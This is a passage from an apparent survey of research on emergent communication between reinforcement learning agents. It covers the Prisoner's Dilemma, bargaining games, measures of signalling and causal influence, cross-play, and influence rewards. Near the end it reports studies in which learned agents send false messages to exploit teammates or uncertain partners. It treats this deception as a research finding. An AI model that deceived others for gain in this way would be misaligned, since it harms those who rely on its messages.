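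One of the tests was a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden picks a prisoner at random and puts him in a room with a light switch, which he may flip for the next visitor to see. When a prisoner declares that everyone has been in the room, they all get 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a switch. In another task, two agents had to identify each other's handwritten digit by exchanging one bit per step. DIAL reached optimal performance and RIAL failed to learn.

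These failures happened among agents that shared a reward, so a useless channel in a social dilemma is weak evidence that the agents' interests conflict. An experiment on a dilemma needs a comparison group with a shared reward to show that the agents could have learned a code.

In a dilemma, DIAL trains the speaker to serve the listener's interests instead of its own, because the gradient that comes back through the channel reduces the *listener's* error. In the Crawford-Sobel game, it would train the speaker to reveal the state as exactly as it can, although the speaker's own reward favours exaggeration. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, reject the practice for competing agents as unfair. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that a continuous channel in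 effect turns the speaker and the listener into one large network, whereas with discrete symbols each agent learns only from its task reward and treats the other as part of its environment. Experiments with self-interested agents therefore mostly train each agent on its own reward, although learning to communicate this way is harder.

### What happens to a message in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the running example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), we can give the agents two symbols, x and y, which mean nothing at the start. Because networks begin with random weights, the listener might happen to cooperate 60% of the time after x and 40% after y.

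| Speaker's own action | Average reward after sending x | Average reward after sending y | Gain from sending x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Defect | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Raising the partner's probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 adds 3 to a cooperating speaker's expected payoff and 4 to a defecting speaker's. Both therefore learn to send x, and the defector has the stronger incentive. Even if x predicts cooperation at first, for example because 70% of those who send x then cooperate and only 30% of those who send y do, that difference disappears as everyone switches to x.

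The listener is also learning, and it gains more from defecting when its partner is more likely to cooperate. While x predicts cooperation, the listener gains 1.7 by defecting after x and 1.3 by defecting after y. Both agents' learning therefore reduces the listener's accidental tendency to cooperate more after x. Once the listener defects after either symbol, both symbols are worth the same to the speaker and its messages drift.

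Cooperation can last a little longer after some messages than after others. When nearly everyone sends x, the listener rarely sees y and hardly updates its response to it. It may have stopped cooperating after x while still cooperating 40% of the time after y, so a speaker that happens to try y benefits until the listener learns to defect after y too. This resembles the secret handshake, but it lasts only while there is some symbol to which the listener hasn't yet learned to defect. A researcher who measured the channel partway through training could find that messages have a real effect on behaviour, even though that effect disappears by the end.

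The same calculation gives a different result in Aumann's stag hunt, where both kinds of hunter also want their partner to hunt stag. Raising the partner's probability of hunting stag from 0 to 1 adds 9 to a stag hunter's payoff but only 1 to a rabbit hunter's. In classical analysis, it matters only that the rabbit hunter gains something from sending the reassuring message. But a learner adjusts faster when more is at stake, so stag hunters should learn to send the message well before rabbit hunters do, and for a while it would be informative. The listener also has some use for the information, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

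### A negotiation with and without free talk

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, which influenced later work in this field, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) put self-interested learners into a bargaining game. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent privately valued a unit of each item at between 0 and 10 points. The agents took turns stating which items they wanted, and the other agent could either accept, which ended the game, or carry on. If they ran out of turns, or if an agent accepted a demand for more items than existed, both got nothing. The turn limit varied at random between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit the first agent learned to wait and make a lopsided offer at the last moment.

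Cao and colleagues gave the agents two channels, each of which could be open or closed. On the proposal channel, an agent saw the division its partner demanded, and that division took effect if the agent accepted. On the symbol channel, which they call linguistic, an agent sent a non-binding message of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of eleven. When only the symbol channel was open, agents still made proposals, but their partners had to accept or refuse without seeing them.

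In one transcript, two self-interested agents bargained over 5 peppers, 5 cherries and 1 strawberry using proposals only. Agent A valued the items at 8, 7 and 1, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. The last three columns show what each demand would have earned the agents if accepted.

| Turn | Agent | Peppers, cherries, strawberries demanded | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3, 4, 4 (more strawberries than exist) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
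| 2 | B | 4, 2, 0 | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 3 | A | 3, 4, 0 | 52 | 21 | 73 |
| 4 | B | 4, 1, 0 | 37 | 35 | 72 |

The best possible total is 77. Between its two offers, B gave up a cherry, the item A valued more highly. Over many games, each agent ended with more than half of the pool's total value to it. The agents were greedier in their first offers than in their final deals, by 0.24 of that value for one agent and 0.18 for the other.

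Cao and colleagues measured success as the two agents' combined reward divided by the highest total possible. They trained 20 pairs in each condition. They also trained prosocial pairs, in which both agents received the sum of the two rewards. This table gives the range containing the middle half of the scores.

| Open channel | Self-interested pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 0.81 to 0.95 | 0.89 to 1.0 |
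| Symbols | 0.61 to 0.94 | 1.0 to 1.0 |
| Both | 0.81 to 0.95 | 0.88 to 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.62 to 0.97 | 0.93 to 1.0 |

Self-interested pairs averaged 0.75 with symbols alone and 0.77 with no channel. They usually sent a single repeated symbol, and one agent took everything, with the agent varying at random. These scores reflect little coordination. An item is worth 5 points on average to a given agent, and the higher of two agents' values averages about 6.8, so an agent that takes the whole pool secures about 73% of the best total without exchanging any information.

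This outcome follows from the rules. With proposals hidden, a smaller demand can't make the partner more likely to accept, so a self-interested agent might as well demand everything. It could use its symbols to promise a generous offer, but generous and greedy agents both want their partner to accept, so the promise is no more informative than "I will cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the proposal channel, the partner can see a greedy demand and refuse it.

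Prosocial pairs did use the symbols, and averaged 0.99 with them, against 0.95 with no channel and 0.93 with proposals. The gain over no channel is small because agents that share a reward already do well without one. If one agent keeps every item that it values above 5 and leaves the rest, the pair should get about 93% of the best total. Cao and colleagues also trained a separate network to guess an agent's private values from its messages. For prosocial pairs, it recovered 81% of agent B's values but only 26% of agent A's, compared with 20% by chance. The agents had split into a speaker, B, which revealed its values, and a listener, A, which chose the division. For self-interested pairs, the network recovered 21% of A's values and 25% of B's, close to chance.

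The results fit this account less well when Cao and colleagues gave every pair the full ten turns. Self-interested agents then averaged 0.74 with symbols and only 0.23 with no channel, a gap the paper does not explain. The symbols may have carried information after all, or the larger network that comes with a channel may have made learning easier, as Lazaridou and Baroni suggest can happen in such comparisons. Prosocial agents also lost their advantage from free symbols in this version, scoring 0.95 with symbols and 0.96 with proposals.

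Cao and colleagues then trained one agent against a community of ten, some self-interested and some prosocial, and tested it on the prosocial ones. A self-interested agent that moved second and had only the symbol channel got the maximum possible reward in every condition. Name tags that let agents recognise one another helped self-interested agents find partners they could exploit. With one prosocial partner in the community and proposals visible, the tags raised a self-interested first mover's share from 0.81 to 0.96. Prosocial agents developed a useful language in only one condition, which had no tags. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents with tags could use them to identify their friends and stopped attending to the messages.

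Cao and colleagues read their results as evidence that language can't emerge without cooperation. They cite Crawford and Sobel for the claim that no communication should be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount, but this overstates the theorem, which allows some communication when the divergence is small. They also give a narrower explanation, which is that their agents had no memory of earlier games, so a liar faced no punishment. Cao and colleagues suggest that repeated play might make cheap talk more credible.

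### How much conflict can communication survive?

Noukhovitch and colleagues set out to correct the impression left by such experiments. They observe that machine learning research had found only negative results on communication between competing agents that use standard reinforcement learning. Because these results came from a few particular games, they built a game in which they could vary the level of conflict.

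The game takes place on a circle. The sender sees its own target, an angle between 0° and 360°, and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and picks an angle. The receiver's target is always b degrees further round the circle than the sender's, and each agent loses points equal to the distance between the chosen angle and its own target. The two targets are the same when b = 0° and on opposite sides of the circle when b = 180°.

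With no information, the receiver's choice is on average 90° from each target, so the agents lose 180 points between them. If the receiver picks an angle between the two targets, the combined loss equals b, the angle separating them, so the room for mutual gain shrinks steadily as this bias grows. At b = 60°, communication could cut the combined loss from 180 to 60, with each agent losing 30 if the receiver picks the midpoint. At b = 180°, the combined loss is 180 whatever angle the receiver picks, and one agent can gain only what the other loses.

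Learned communication shrank in much the same way. Noukhovitch and colleagues, who used ordinary learning algorithms in partially competitive games, summarise their finding as communication being proportional to cooperation. So self-interest alone doesn't stop agents from communicating, and the degree of conflict matters a great deal. This is closer to Crawford and Sobel's proof than the all-or-nothing reading from 2018 was.

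They also separate communication from manipulation. Suppose b = 120° and the sender gets the receiver to land exactly on the sender's target. The sender then loses nothing and the receiver loses 120 points, when it could have lost 90 by ignoring the channel. The messages depend on the target and change what the receiver does, but the receiver is worse off for listening. At b = 60°, the receiver would lose only 60 points from the same behaviour, so it would still gain from listening. Whether a receiver has been manipulated therefore depends on how it would have done without the channel.

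Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game, but could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' result for the symbol channel. They found that agent A learned to hide its proposals, which makes sense if an offer reveals information about A's values that helps B more than it helps A. They conclude that communication emerges in this game only if both agents benefit from it. After a small change to the rules, competing agents did learn to communicate. The 2018 result is therefore better read as a finding about one set of bargaining rules than as a law about self-interested agents.

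### When agents don't know what game they are in

In all of these experiments, the degree of conflict was fixed during training. People often have to work out whether someone's interests match their own, and talking might help. *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023) began a line of work on agents that face a mixture of games and can't be sure which one they are playing. A journal version of the communication study followed as *Learning in public goods games* (2025).

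The game is a public goods game with an unusual range. Each of n players has c coins and either contributes them all or keeps them. The pot grows by a factor f, and everyone gets an equal share of it. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, a companion study, give the payoffs for two players with four coins each:

| Factor f | Both contribute | Lone contributor | Lone free-rider | Neither contributes | Gain from free-riding |
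|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 14 | 7 | 11 | 4 | −3 |

At f = 0.5, contributing wastes money, so everyone should keep their coins. At f = 3.5, each player does best by contributing, whatever the others do. The game is a social dilemma only when f is between 1 and 2. For two players with four coins each, free-riding gains a player 4 − 2f whatever the other does, so greed and fear are equal.

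Each agent sees the true f plus random noise. The 2024 study measured the effect of this uncertainty alone, without a message channel. The uncertainty substantially reduced cooperation, even in games where contributing was clearly the best choice. For example, an agent that observes an f of 1.8 when the true value is 2.2 will keep its coins and earn less than if it had contributed.

A message channel could help by letting agents pool their readings. If two agents' errors are independent and equally large, the average of their readings has an error about 30% smaller than either reading alone. But a contribution from one player adds 2f to the other's payoff, and 2f is positive in all of these games. Each agent therefore gains when its partner contributes, whatever the value of f, and has an incentive to make the partner believe that f is high. By Barton's argument, messages carry no information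 under these incentives.

In *Learning in public goods games*, agents that knew the factor f learned to deceive and exploit agents that were uncertain about it. For example, if f is actually 1.5, an informed agent that convinces its partner that f is 3.5 can free-ride and collect 7 while the partner gets 3. When all agents were equally uncertain, communication could raise cooperation in the whole group.

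The second finding is more surprising, because equally uncertain agents have the same reason to exaggerate. This may be because an agent that doesn't know f well can't easily learn when a false message would benefit it. It will often be in a game where contributing benefits everyone, so a message that persuades the others to contribute is good for them too. If this is right, uncertainty about f kept communication useful, and better-informed agents would be worse partners to talk to.

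### Learners that never settle

Garrido-Merchán treats the Crawford-Sobel bound as an upper limit for any learning agent. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) shows that a simple reinforcement learner can stay above it indefinitely.

Calvano and colleagues' sender is a Q-learner that keeps a table of estimated values, one for each pair of state and message. It sends messages with high estimated values more often, and occasionally picks one at random. The state is one of K evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, with K = 21 in the simulations. The receiver does not have to learn, because at every step it knows the sender's current policy and picks the best action given the message. They have in mind a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts, where the hosts can work out the algorithm's policy faster than it changes.

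When the sender and receiver want the same action, babbling breaks down on its own. Suppose the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in one state. The receiver's response to that message shifts a little towards that state, which raises the sender's reward for using it there, so the sender uses it more. The same shift lowers the reward in distant states, where the sender stops using the message. Calvano and colleagues measure success on a scale from 0, which is what the players get without information, to 1, which is full revelation. They prove that any stable outcome scores at least 0.98 with 21 states. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.995.

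The learner doesn't reach 1, even when it starts there. The sender has to explore in order to learn, so it sometimes picks messages at random. The receiver therefore discounts extreme messages a little and chooses an action nearer the middle. The sender then does better by exaggerating, which makes the receiver even more cautious, and states near the two ends begin to share messages.

Calvano and colleagues prove that when the bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 with 21 states), the learner never settles on any Crawford-Sobel equilibrium. It could settle only near an equilibrium, so its behaviour keeps changing. In the simulations, the highest states shared one or more stable messages. In each lower state, the sender kept switching to the message of a state above it, because it wanted a higher action. Eventually the sender used the lowest state's former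 message only when exploring at random. The receiver came to treat that message as uninformative and answered with an action near the middle, so the sender began using it in middle states, and the process repeated. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an escalator.

At any moment, though, most states below the top group had nearly their own message, and a receiver that knew the current code could read it. This leaves room to score above the equilibrium limit. In the continuous version of the game with a bias of 0.1, the best equilibrium splits the states at 0.3. The receiver's average squared error is then (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 for no information, which gives a score of about 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.27 at a bias of 0.2. In the simulations, which used biases of 0.1 and 0.2, both players did better than in the best equilibrium.

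The sender benefits from an informative code even though it keeps trying to exaggerate. When the receiver always responds with its best estimate of the state, the sender's average loss equals the receiver's plus b². Once the receiver allows for exaggeration, the sender therefore gains nothing from it on average, and is worse off if it destroys information. A perfectly rational sender still exaggerates in each state. The learner has the same incentive in each state, but it changes its messages gradually enough for the receiver to keep up.

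The result depends heavily on that receiver's perfect knowledge of the sender's policy, which means that only the sender has to learn and the receiver always pays attention to its messages. Calvano and colleagues show that a receiver that learns faster than the sender is also enough. They conjecture that with a slower receiver, less information would get through and the channel might collapse into babbling. However, they cite 2023 simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides were reinforcement learners and still exchanged a substantial amount of information.

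All of this concerns facts the receiver wants to know. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a receiver that always chose its best response to the sender's policy would defect from the first round whatever the message, so the sender would have no reaction to learn from.

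## How do learned protocols fail, and how can one tell?

If agents earn more with a communication channel than without one, researchers still know little about how the agents used it. The messages may have been informative but ignored, the listener may have understood them differently from the speaker, or one agent may have used the channel to cheat the others. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the speaker's behavior separately from the listener's.

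### Signalling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it has observed or on what it does next. It shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than it would with no message. Most agents with a channel will meet these loose definitions at least slightly, so it is more useful to measure how much they signal and listen.

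An agent can signal without anyone listening. Suppose that two agents behave like this partway through training on the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Message | How often the speaker sends it | Speaker then cooperates | Listener then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| y | 50% | 10% | 30% |

An observer can correctly predict the speaker's action from its message 90% of the time, but the listener cooperates 30% of the time whichever message it receives.

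A common measure, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ_a Σ_m p(a, m) · ln [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ].

The measure is 0 if the message doesn't help to predict the action. It is 0.37 for the speaker in the table, and would be 0.69 (ln 2) if the message predicted the action perfectly. If a stands for the listener's action instead, the same formula gives 0. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures in use and found only one meant to detect listening.

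They then showed that the gap matters in practice. Pairs of self-interested learners played games with two, four or eight actions per player, and had slightly more symbols than actions. One agent sent a symbol, the other replied with one, and both then acted simultaneously.

When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, they ended with an average reward of 1.001, about the payoff for mutual defection, and a speaker consistency of 0. They also didn't learn to use the channel in a game where they only had to agree on one of two outcomes. Agents that always face the same payoffs can adapt directly to each other's habits and don't need messages.

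Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round and showed them to both agents. Speaker consistency rose well above zero, and when they inspected the policies, one agent seemed to be announcing its next move. To check this, they trained more agents with a scrambled channel, which replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived.

| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
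|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency, normal channel | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Speaker consistency, scrambled channel | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Speaker consistency, message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Speaker consistency, separate networks for actions and messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Reward, normal channel | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
| Reward, scrambled channel | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 |

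The agents' messages indicated their moves just as clearly when no other agent could receive them. The third and fourth rows show why. In the normal design, one network produces both the action and the message from the same internal layer. To act well, the network has to group games by the action they call for, so a message output that reads from that layer will tend to give different symbols for different actions, even if the output's weights are random. The effect almost disappears when separate networks produce the action and the message.

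The listener had little reason to attend to the messages anyway. Lowe and colleagues trained other networks to predict an agent's action, and leaving out the agent's message barely reduced their accuracy, because the payoffs already gave the same information. Agents that played repeatedly and remembered the last five rounds showed the same pattern of signalling. These were mixed-motive games, but few were social dilemmas, since only about one in 144 random two-by-two games has the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

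### How to test whether a message matters

Lowe and colleagues accept a higher reward as evidence that agents use a channel if one group trains with the channel from the start and another trains without it. Even then, the higher reward may come from the larger network that a channel requires. A scrambled channel is a better control because it keeps the network the same size.

Switching off the channel after training is a worse test. A network that has always received symbols may break down when it receives zeros instead, even if the symbols carried no information. When researchers compare two learning methods, the one with the higher reward may have taught its agents to act better, not to communicate better. An unchanged reward doesn't prove that the channel is unused either, since agents may use messages to reach an outcome that others reach by habit.

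It is more informative to change the message and see what the listener does. Lowe and colleagues propose a measure called the causal influence of communication. For a single game it is

CIC = Σ_m Σ_a p(m) p(a | m) · ln [ p(a | m) / p(a) ],

where p(m) is the probability that the speaker sends m in that game, p(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after receiving m, and p(a) is the average of p(a | m) over the speaker's messages. The test works as follows:

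1. Freeze both trained agents and generate a new game.
2. Record the probability with which the speaker would send each symbol.
3. Give the listener each symbol in turn, keeping everything else it observes the same, and record its action probabilities.
4. Calculate the formula for that game.
5. Repeat this for many games and average the results.

The calculation has to be done separately for each game. Instantaneous coordination, the older measure of listening, compares one agent's messages with the other's actions across all games pooled together, so it can miss listening that does occur. Suppose a speaker always announces its move truthfully and the listener always picks the best reply. If the best reply to "A" is A in half of the games and B in the other half, the pooled data show no connection between message and action, although the listener relies on the message every time.

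By the formula above, causal influence is 0 when messages make no difference. For the values that Lowe and colleagues report, the minimum is instead the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, so only the amount above that minimum indicates influence. The average was 1.408 with two actions, against a minimum of 1.386, and 2.303 with eight actions, equal to the minimum. The value was within 2% of the minimum in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

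Because the measure weights each symbol by how often the speaker sends it, it can make a listener seem less responsive than it is. The listener from the previous section cooperated 60% of the time after x and 40% after y. If the speaker sends both symbols equally often, causal influence is 0.020, but if it sends x 95% of the time, the value falls to 0.004. Weighting all symbols equally would show how the listener would react to a message it rarely hears. The basic version also measures only the effect on the listener's next action. For longer games, Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a small sample of messages and tracking the behaviour of nearby agents over more steps.

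Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, add a measure of sensitivity, which counts how many other symbols would have changed what the listener did. They add it because, under the original definition, an agent counts as a listener even if it reacts to every symbol in the same way, as long as it reacts differently to silence.

### A channel that nobody finds

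A causal influence of zero can mean that the agents babble, or that they never used the channel. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) built a maze in which the second problem is severe. A sender and a receiver are in separate rooms. The receiver has to leave by one of two exits, and only the sender knows which is correct. The sender's hint arrives only if both agents are standing in working phone booths. They share a reward of 1 for the correct exit and −0.5 for the wrong one.

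A receiver that guesses earns 0.25 on average, and one that always understands the hint earns 1. But walking to a booth earns nothing by itself. The sender has to reach its booth while the receiver is in the other one and give different hints for different exits, and the receiver has to act on the difference. Until all of this happens, agents that visit the booths do no better than agents that don't, so neither agent has an incentive to go back.

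Lo and colleagues tried five existing methods, including two that give the learning algorithm the full state of the maze during training. None of them found the booth within the time limit, and all ended with the same score as guessing. One method rewarded agents for messages that change what others do. This didn't help, because messages have no effect in most of the maze.

Lo and colleagues' method first gives the agents a bonus for reaching places where one agent's actions can change what another observes. With this bonus, the sender took the shortest route to the booth. The agents then trained with DIAL, which passes gradients through the channel, and scored well above guessing. When Lo and colleagues removed either the bonus or DIAL, the score returned to 0.25, so the agents needed help both to find the channel and to work out a code for it.

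The agents shared their reward, so this experiment doesn't involve a dilemma. To tell the failure from babbling, a researcher can count how often a message changes what another agent *observes*. With the older methods, this almost never happened in the maze. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Lowe and colleagues tested, the agents received every symbol and still defected. A dilemma in a large simulated world could involve both problems.

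### Full reward without a shared meaning

Agents can use a channel successfully without agreeing about what the signals mean. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen when agents can't observe each other's surroundings. In each round of its game, a sender sees either red or green and sends a signal, and a receiver then opens or closes a switch. Both get 1 if the action suits the colour and −1 if not. The sender never sees the action, the receiver never sees the colour, and neither knows in advance which action goes with which colour. The agents swap roles between rounds.

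Suppose that red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. These two agents never make a mistake:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sends when it sees red | x | y |
| Sends when it sees green | y | x |
| When it receives x | closes the switch | opens the switch |
| When it receives y | opens the switch | closes the switch |

When A sees red it sends x, and B correctly opens the switch. But A closes the switch when it receives x. The agents have learned opposite codes for messages from A to B and from B to A. If A assumed that B responded to x as A does, it would wrongly conclude that red calls for closing the switch.

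Kondylidis and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the full reward of 1.00, but the receiver did what the sender would have done with the same signal in only 49% of rounds. The two nearly always agreed in about 40% of the runs and almost never agreed in another 40%. A third agent then joined, and after another 10,000 rounds the average reward was only 0.80. Pairs that had agreed on the meanings returned to full coordination, while pairs that had relied on opposite codes did not.

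| Who could interact at first | Reward | Receiver acted as sender would have | Change | Reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 1.00 | 49% | a third agent joins | 0.80 |
| 3 agents, all with one another | 0.99 | 98% | a fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| 3 agents, two of them kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | everyone interacts | 0.71 |

Three agents that all interact avoid the problem because they can't tell who sent a signal. If A and B used opposite codes, C would sometimes receive x for red and sometimes x for green, and would often guess wrong. A and B therefore have to send the same signals, as do B and C, by the same argument. But if A and C never meet, both listen only to B, and B can use the opposite code to theirs without causing errors. Four agents in two separate groups failed in the same way, so a larger population isn't enough.

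All of these agents received the same reward, so the result comes from a coordination task, not a social dilemma. Causal influence would be high here because each signal determines what the receiver does. A researcher can detect the misunderstanding by feeding an agent's own signal back to it and comparing its response with its partner's, or by introducing a new partner. Swapping the roles and looking only at the score may not be enough. In *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (2020), agents trained with self-play communicated well in roles opposite to those they had trained in, but still hadn't learned the same vocabulary for both roles.

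### Codes that strangers can't read

Two agents that understand each other perfectly may be unable to communicate with any others. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) explain in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* that if a speaker swaps two symbols and its listener swaps their meanings, the pair earns the same reward. When sending symbols carries no penalty, many codes are therefore equally good, and agents settle on one arbitrarily in each training run. With five symbols and three things to name, there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 codes that use one symbol for each thing. If all were equally likely, two pairs trained separately would have a 1 in 60 chance of sharing a code.

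Researchers test for this with cross-play, which pairs senders with receivers they have "never encountered nor influenced during training" (*Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, 2020).

Cope and Schoots trained six agents separately on a game with three things to name and five symbols. A teacher and a student first both see each thing in turn, while the teacher sends a symbol for it. Only the teacher sees the next thing, which is one of the same three, and the student has to name it from the teacher's symbol. Each agent scored perfectly when it played both roles. When Cope and Schoots paired different agents, the average accuracy was 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The students could have learned the new teacher's code in the opening steps, but they had memorised one code in training and kept using it.

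Shuffling the symbols at random before each training game raised accuracy with unfamiliar partners to 0.96. A fixed code no longer worked, so students learned to infer the code from the first steps of each game. The teachers behaved as before and couldn't adapt to a code that another agent had chosen, but this game didn't require them to.

Agents trained separately also do badly when grouped together in tasks that involve movement. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023) tested four ways of learning to communicate on a maze task in which agents look for a goal, with at most 512 steps per attempt. Mixed groups took between 440 and 492 steps on average. In a hunting task, all mixed groups had negative scores. The comparison did not include agents without a communication channel, so some of the loss may come from incompatible movement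 habits rather than incompatible codes.

These experiments rewarded cooperation directly, and Cope and Schoots suggest trying their method on sequential social dilemmas next. A version of the problem does appear in a social dilemma simulated by Song and colleagues, where conditional and specious cooperators each cooperate with their own kind but defect against each other. Testing either group alone would show perfect cooperation, while cross-play between the groups would reveal the defection.

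### Messages that mislead

Neither the failures described so far nor deception by a learning agent requires bad intent. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a team to maximise its total reward while exchanging messages. They then replaced one member with an agent that trained only on its own reward, and kept the other agents' policies fixed.

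In one task, six agents explored a grid and earned a reward for entering cells that nobody had visited. In another, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without occupying the same cell. The table gives the average reward per agent:

| | Exploring: selfish agent | Exploring: each of the others | Reaching goals: selfish agent | Reaching goals: each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team cooperative | – | 67.1 | – | 29.1 |
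| Selfish agent can't send messages | 45.5 | 58.6 | 17.8 | 28.0 |
| Selfish agent sends messages | 103.7 | 45.6 | 37.7 | 8.9 |
| Others retrain alongside it | 32.9 | 60.8 | 5.6 | 27.1 |

Being able to send messages more than doubled the selfish agent's reward in both tasks. In the exploring task, this mostly moved reward from the others to the selfish agent, and the group's total hardly changed. In the other task, the selfish agent gained 20 points while the 15 other agents together lost about 290.

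To find out what the messages conveyed, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observations from its messages. When they applied the network to the selfish agent's messages, it produced a false picture of which cells that agent had visited. The other agents' estimates of the explored area also became wrong. The selfish agent had learned to send whatever made the others leave more for it, though nobody had rewarded it for lying. When Blumenkamp and Prorok gave it an area that it didn't share with the others, its messages no longer affected the rewards.

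This is a mixed-motive setting, since the agents compete for a limited supply of rewards, but Blumenkamp and Prorok didn't check whether it meets the conditions for a social dilemma. The listeners were also unusually easy to fool, because they had learned to trust messages in a fully cooperative team and couldn't change their policies. Once they could retrain, they recovered most of their losses, and the selfish agent earned less than when it couldn't send messages. Retraining also let the listeners adjust to how the selfish agent moved, so the result doesn't show how much they gained by distrusting its messages.

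Measures of signalling and listening alone can't reveal a deceiver, as in the circle game of Noukhovitch and colleagues. The researcher also has to compare the messages with what the speaker observed, and check whether the listeners would do better without the messages. In the exploring task, each of the other agents earned 45.6 when the selfish agent could send messages and 58.6 when it couldn't.

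## What changes to the learner or the channel make messages count?

Researchers have tried two kinds of remedy for channels that agents ignore or misuse. Some change what the agents train on, for example by adding a reward for messages that others react to. Others change what a message does, for example by letting it carry reward or by having the simulator enforce a deal. With either remedy, a higher score can mean that communication helped the agents overcome the dilemma or that the new rewards removed the dilemma. To tell which, we can check how much a self-interested agent would still gain by defecting.

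### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pay an agent for changing what other agents do. The agent's reward becomes αe + βc, where e is its ordinary reward, c is its influence, and α and β are weights that the researchers choose. When agents send messages, the speaker's influence is

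c = Σ_j Σ_a p(a | m, s_j) · ln [ p(a | m, s_j) / p(a | s_j) ],

where m is the message it sent one step earlier, s_j is what listener j observes, and a runs over the listener's possible actions. As in the causal influence measure of Lowe and colleagues, p(a | s_j) averages the listener's action probabilities over the messages that the speaker might have sent, but here the speaker gets the value for the message it actually sent.

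Suppose in Cleanup an agent near the apples can send x or y to an agent at the river. The listener has a 90% chance of leaving for the apples after x and a 10% chance after y.

| How often the speaker sends x | Listener's average chance of leaving | Influence of x | Influence of y | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 18% | 1.24 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The speaker gets the largest reward for a rare message that reverses the listener's plan, but its average reward is higher if it sends both messages often. The reward doesn't depend on whether there are any apples, so a speaker that chose between x and y by tossing a coin would also average 0.37 for as long as the listener kept reacting.

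Jaques and colleagues rely on the listener to prevent this. The listener learns its actions only from its ordinary reward, so it should stop reacting to messages that don't help it, and a speaker that lies should lose its influence. They acknowledge that this may not hold when agents meet only once. It doesn't help in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where a listener trained on its own reward learns to defect after every message, so the speaker has no influence to be rewarded for.

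Their first experiment had no message channel and rewarded agents for influencing others through their actions. In one Cleanup run, the agent that received this bonus learned to move only when going for an apple. Others could then tell from its movements whether there were apples beyond their own view. In a separate test, an agent could free another from a box but gained no apples for it. Ordinary learners never opened the box, while agents with the influence bonus opened it in 88% of trials, because freeing the other agent greatly changed its behaviour.

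The second experiment gave all five agents a channel, and a third had each agent estimate its own influence by learning to predict what the others would do. These are the final group rewards:

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only, no channel | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, the 2018 method | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
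| Influence through actions, estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Agents with the influence bonus scored roughly twice as high as ordinary learners when they used messages, but they scored slightly higher still in both games when they used only actions. The fairest comparison for the channel is with agents that had it but no bonus. The agents with the bonus learned faster than these and scored significantly higher for most of training.

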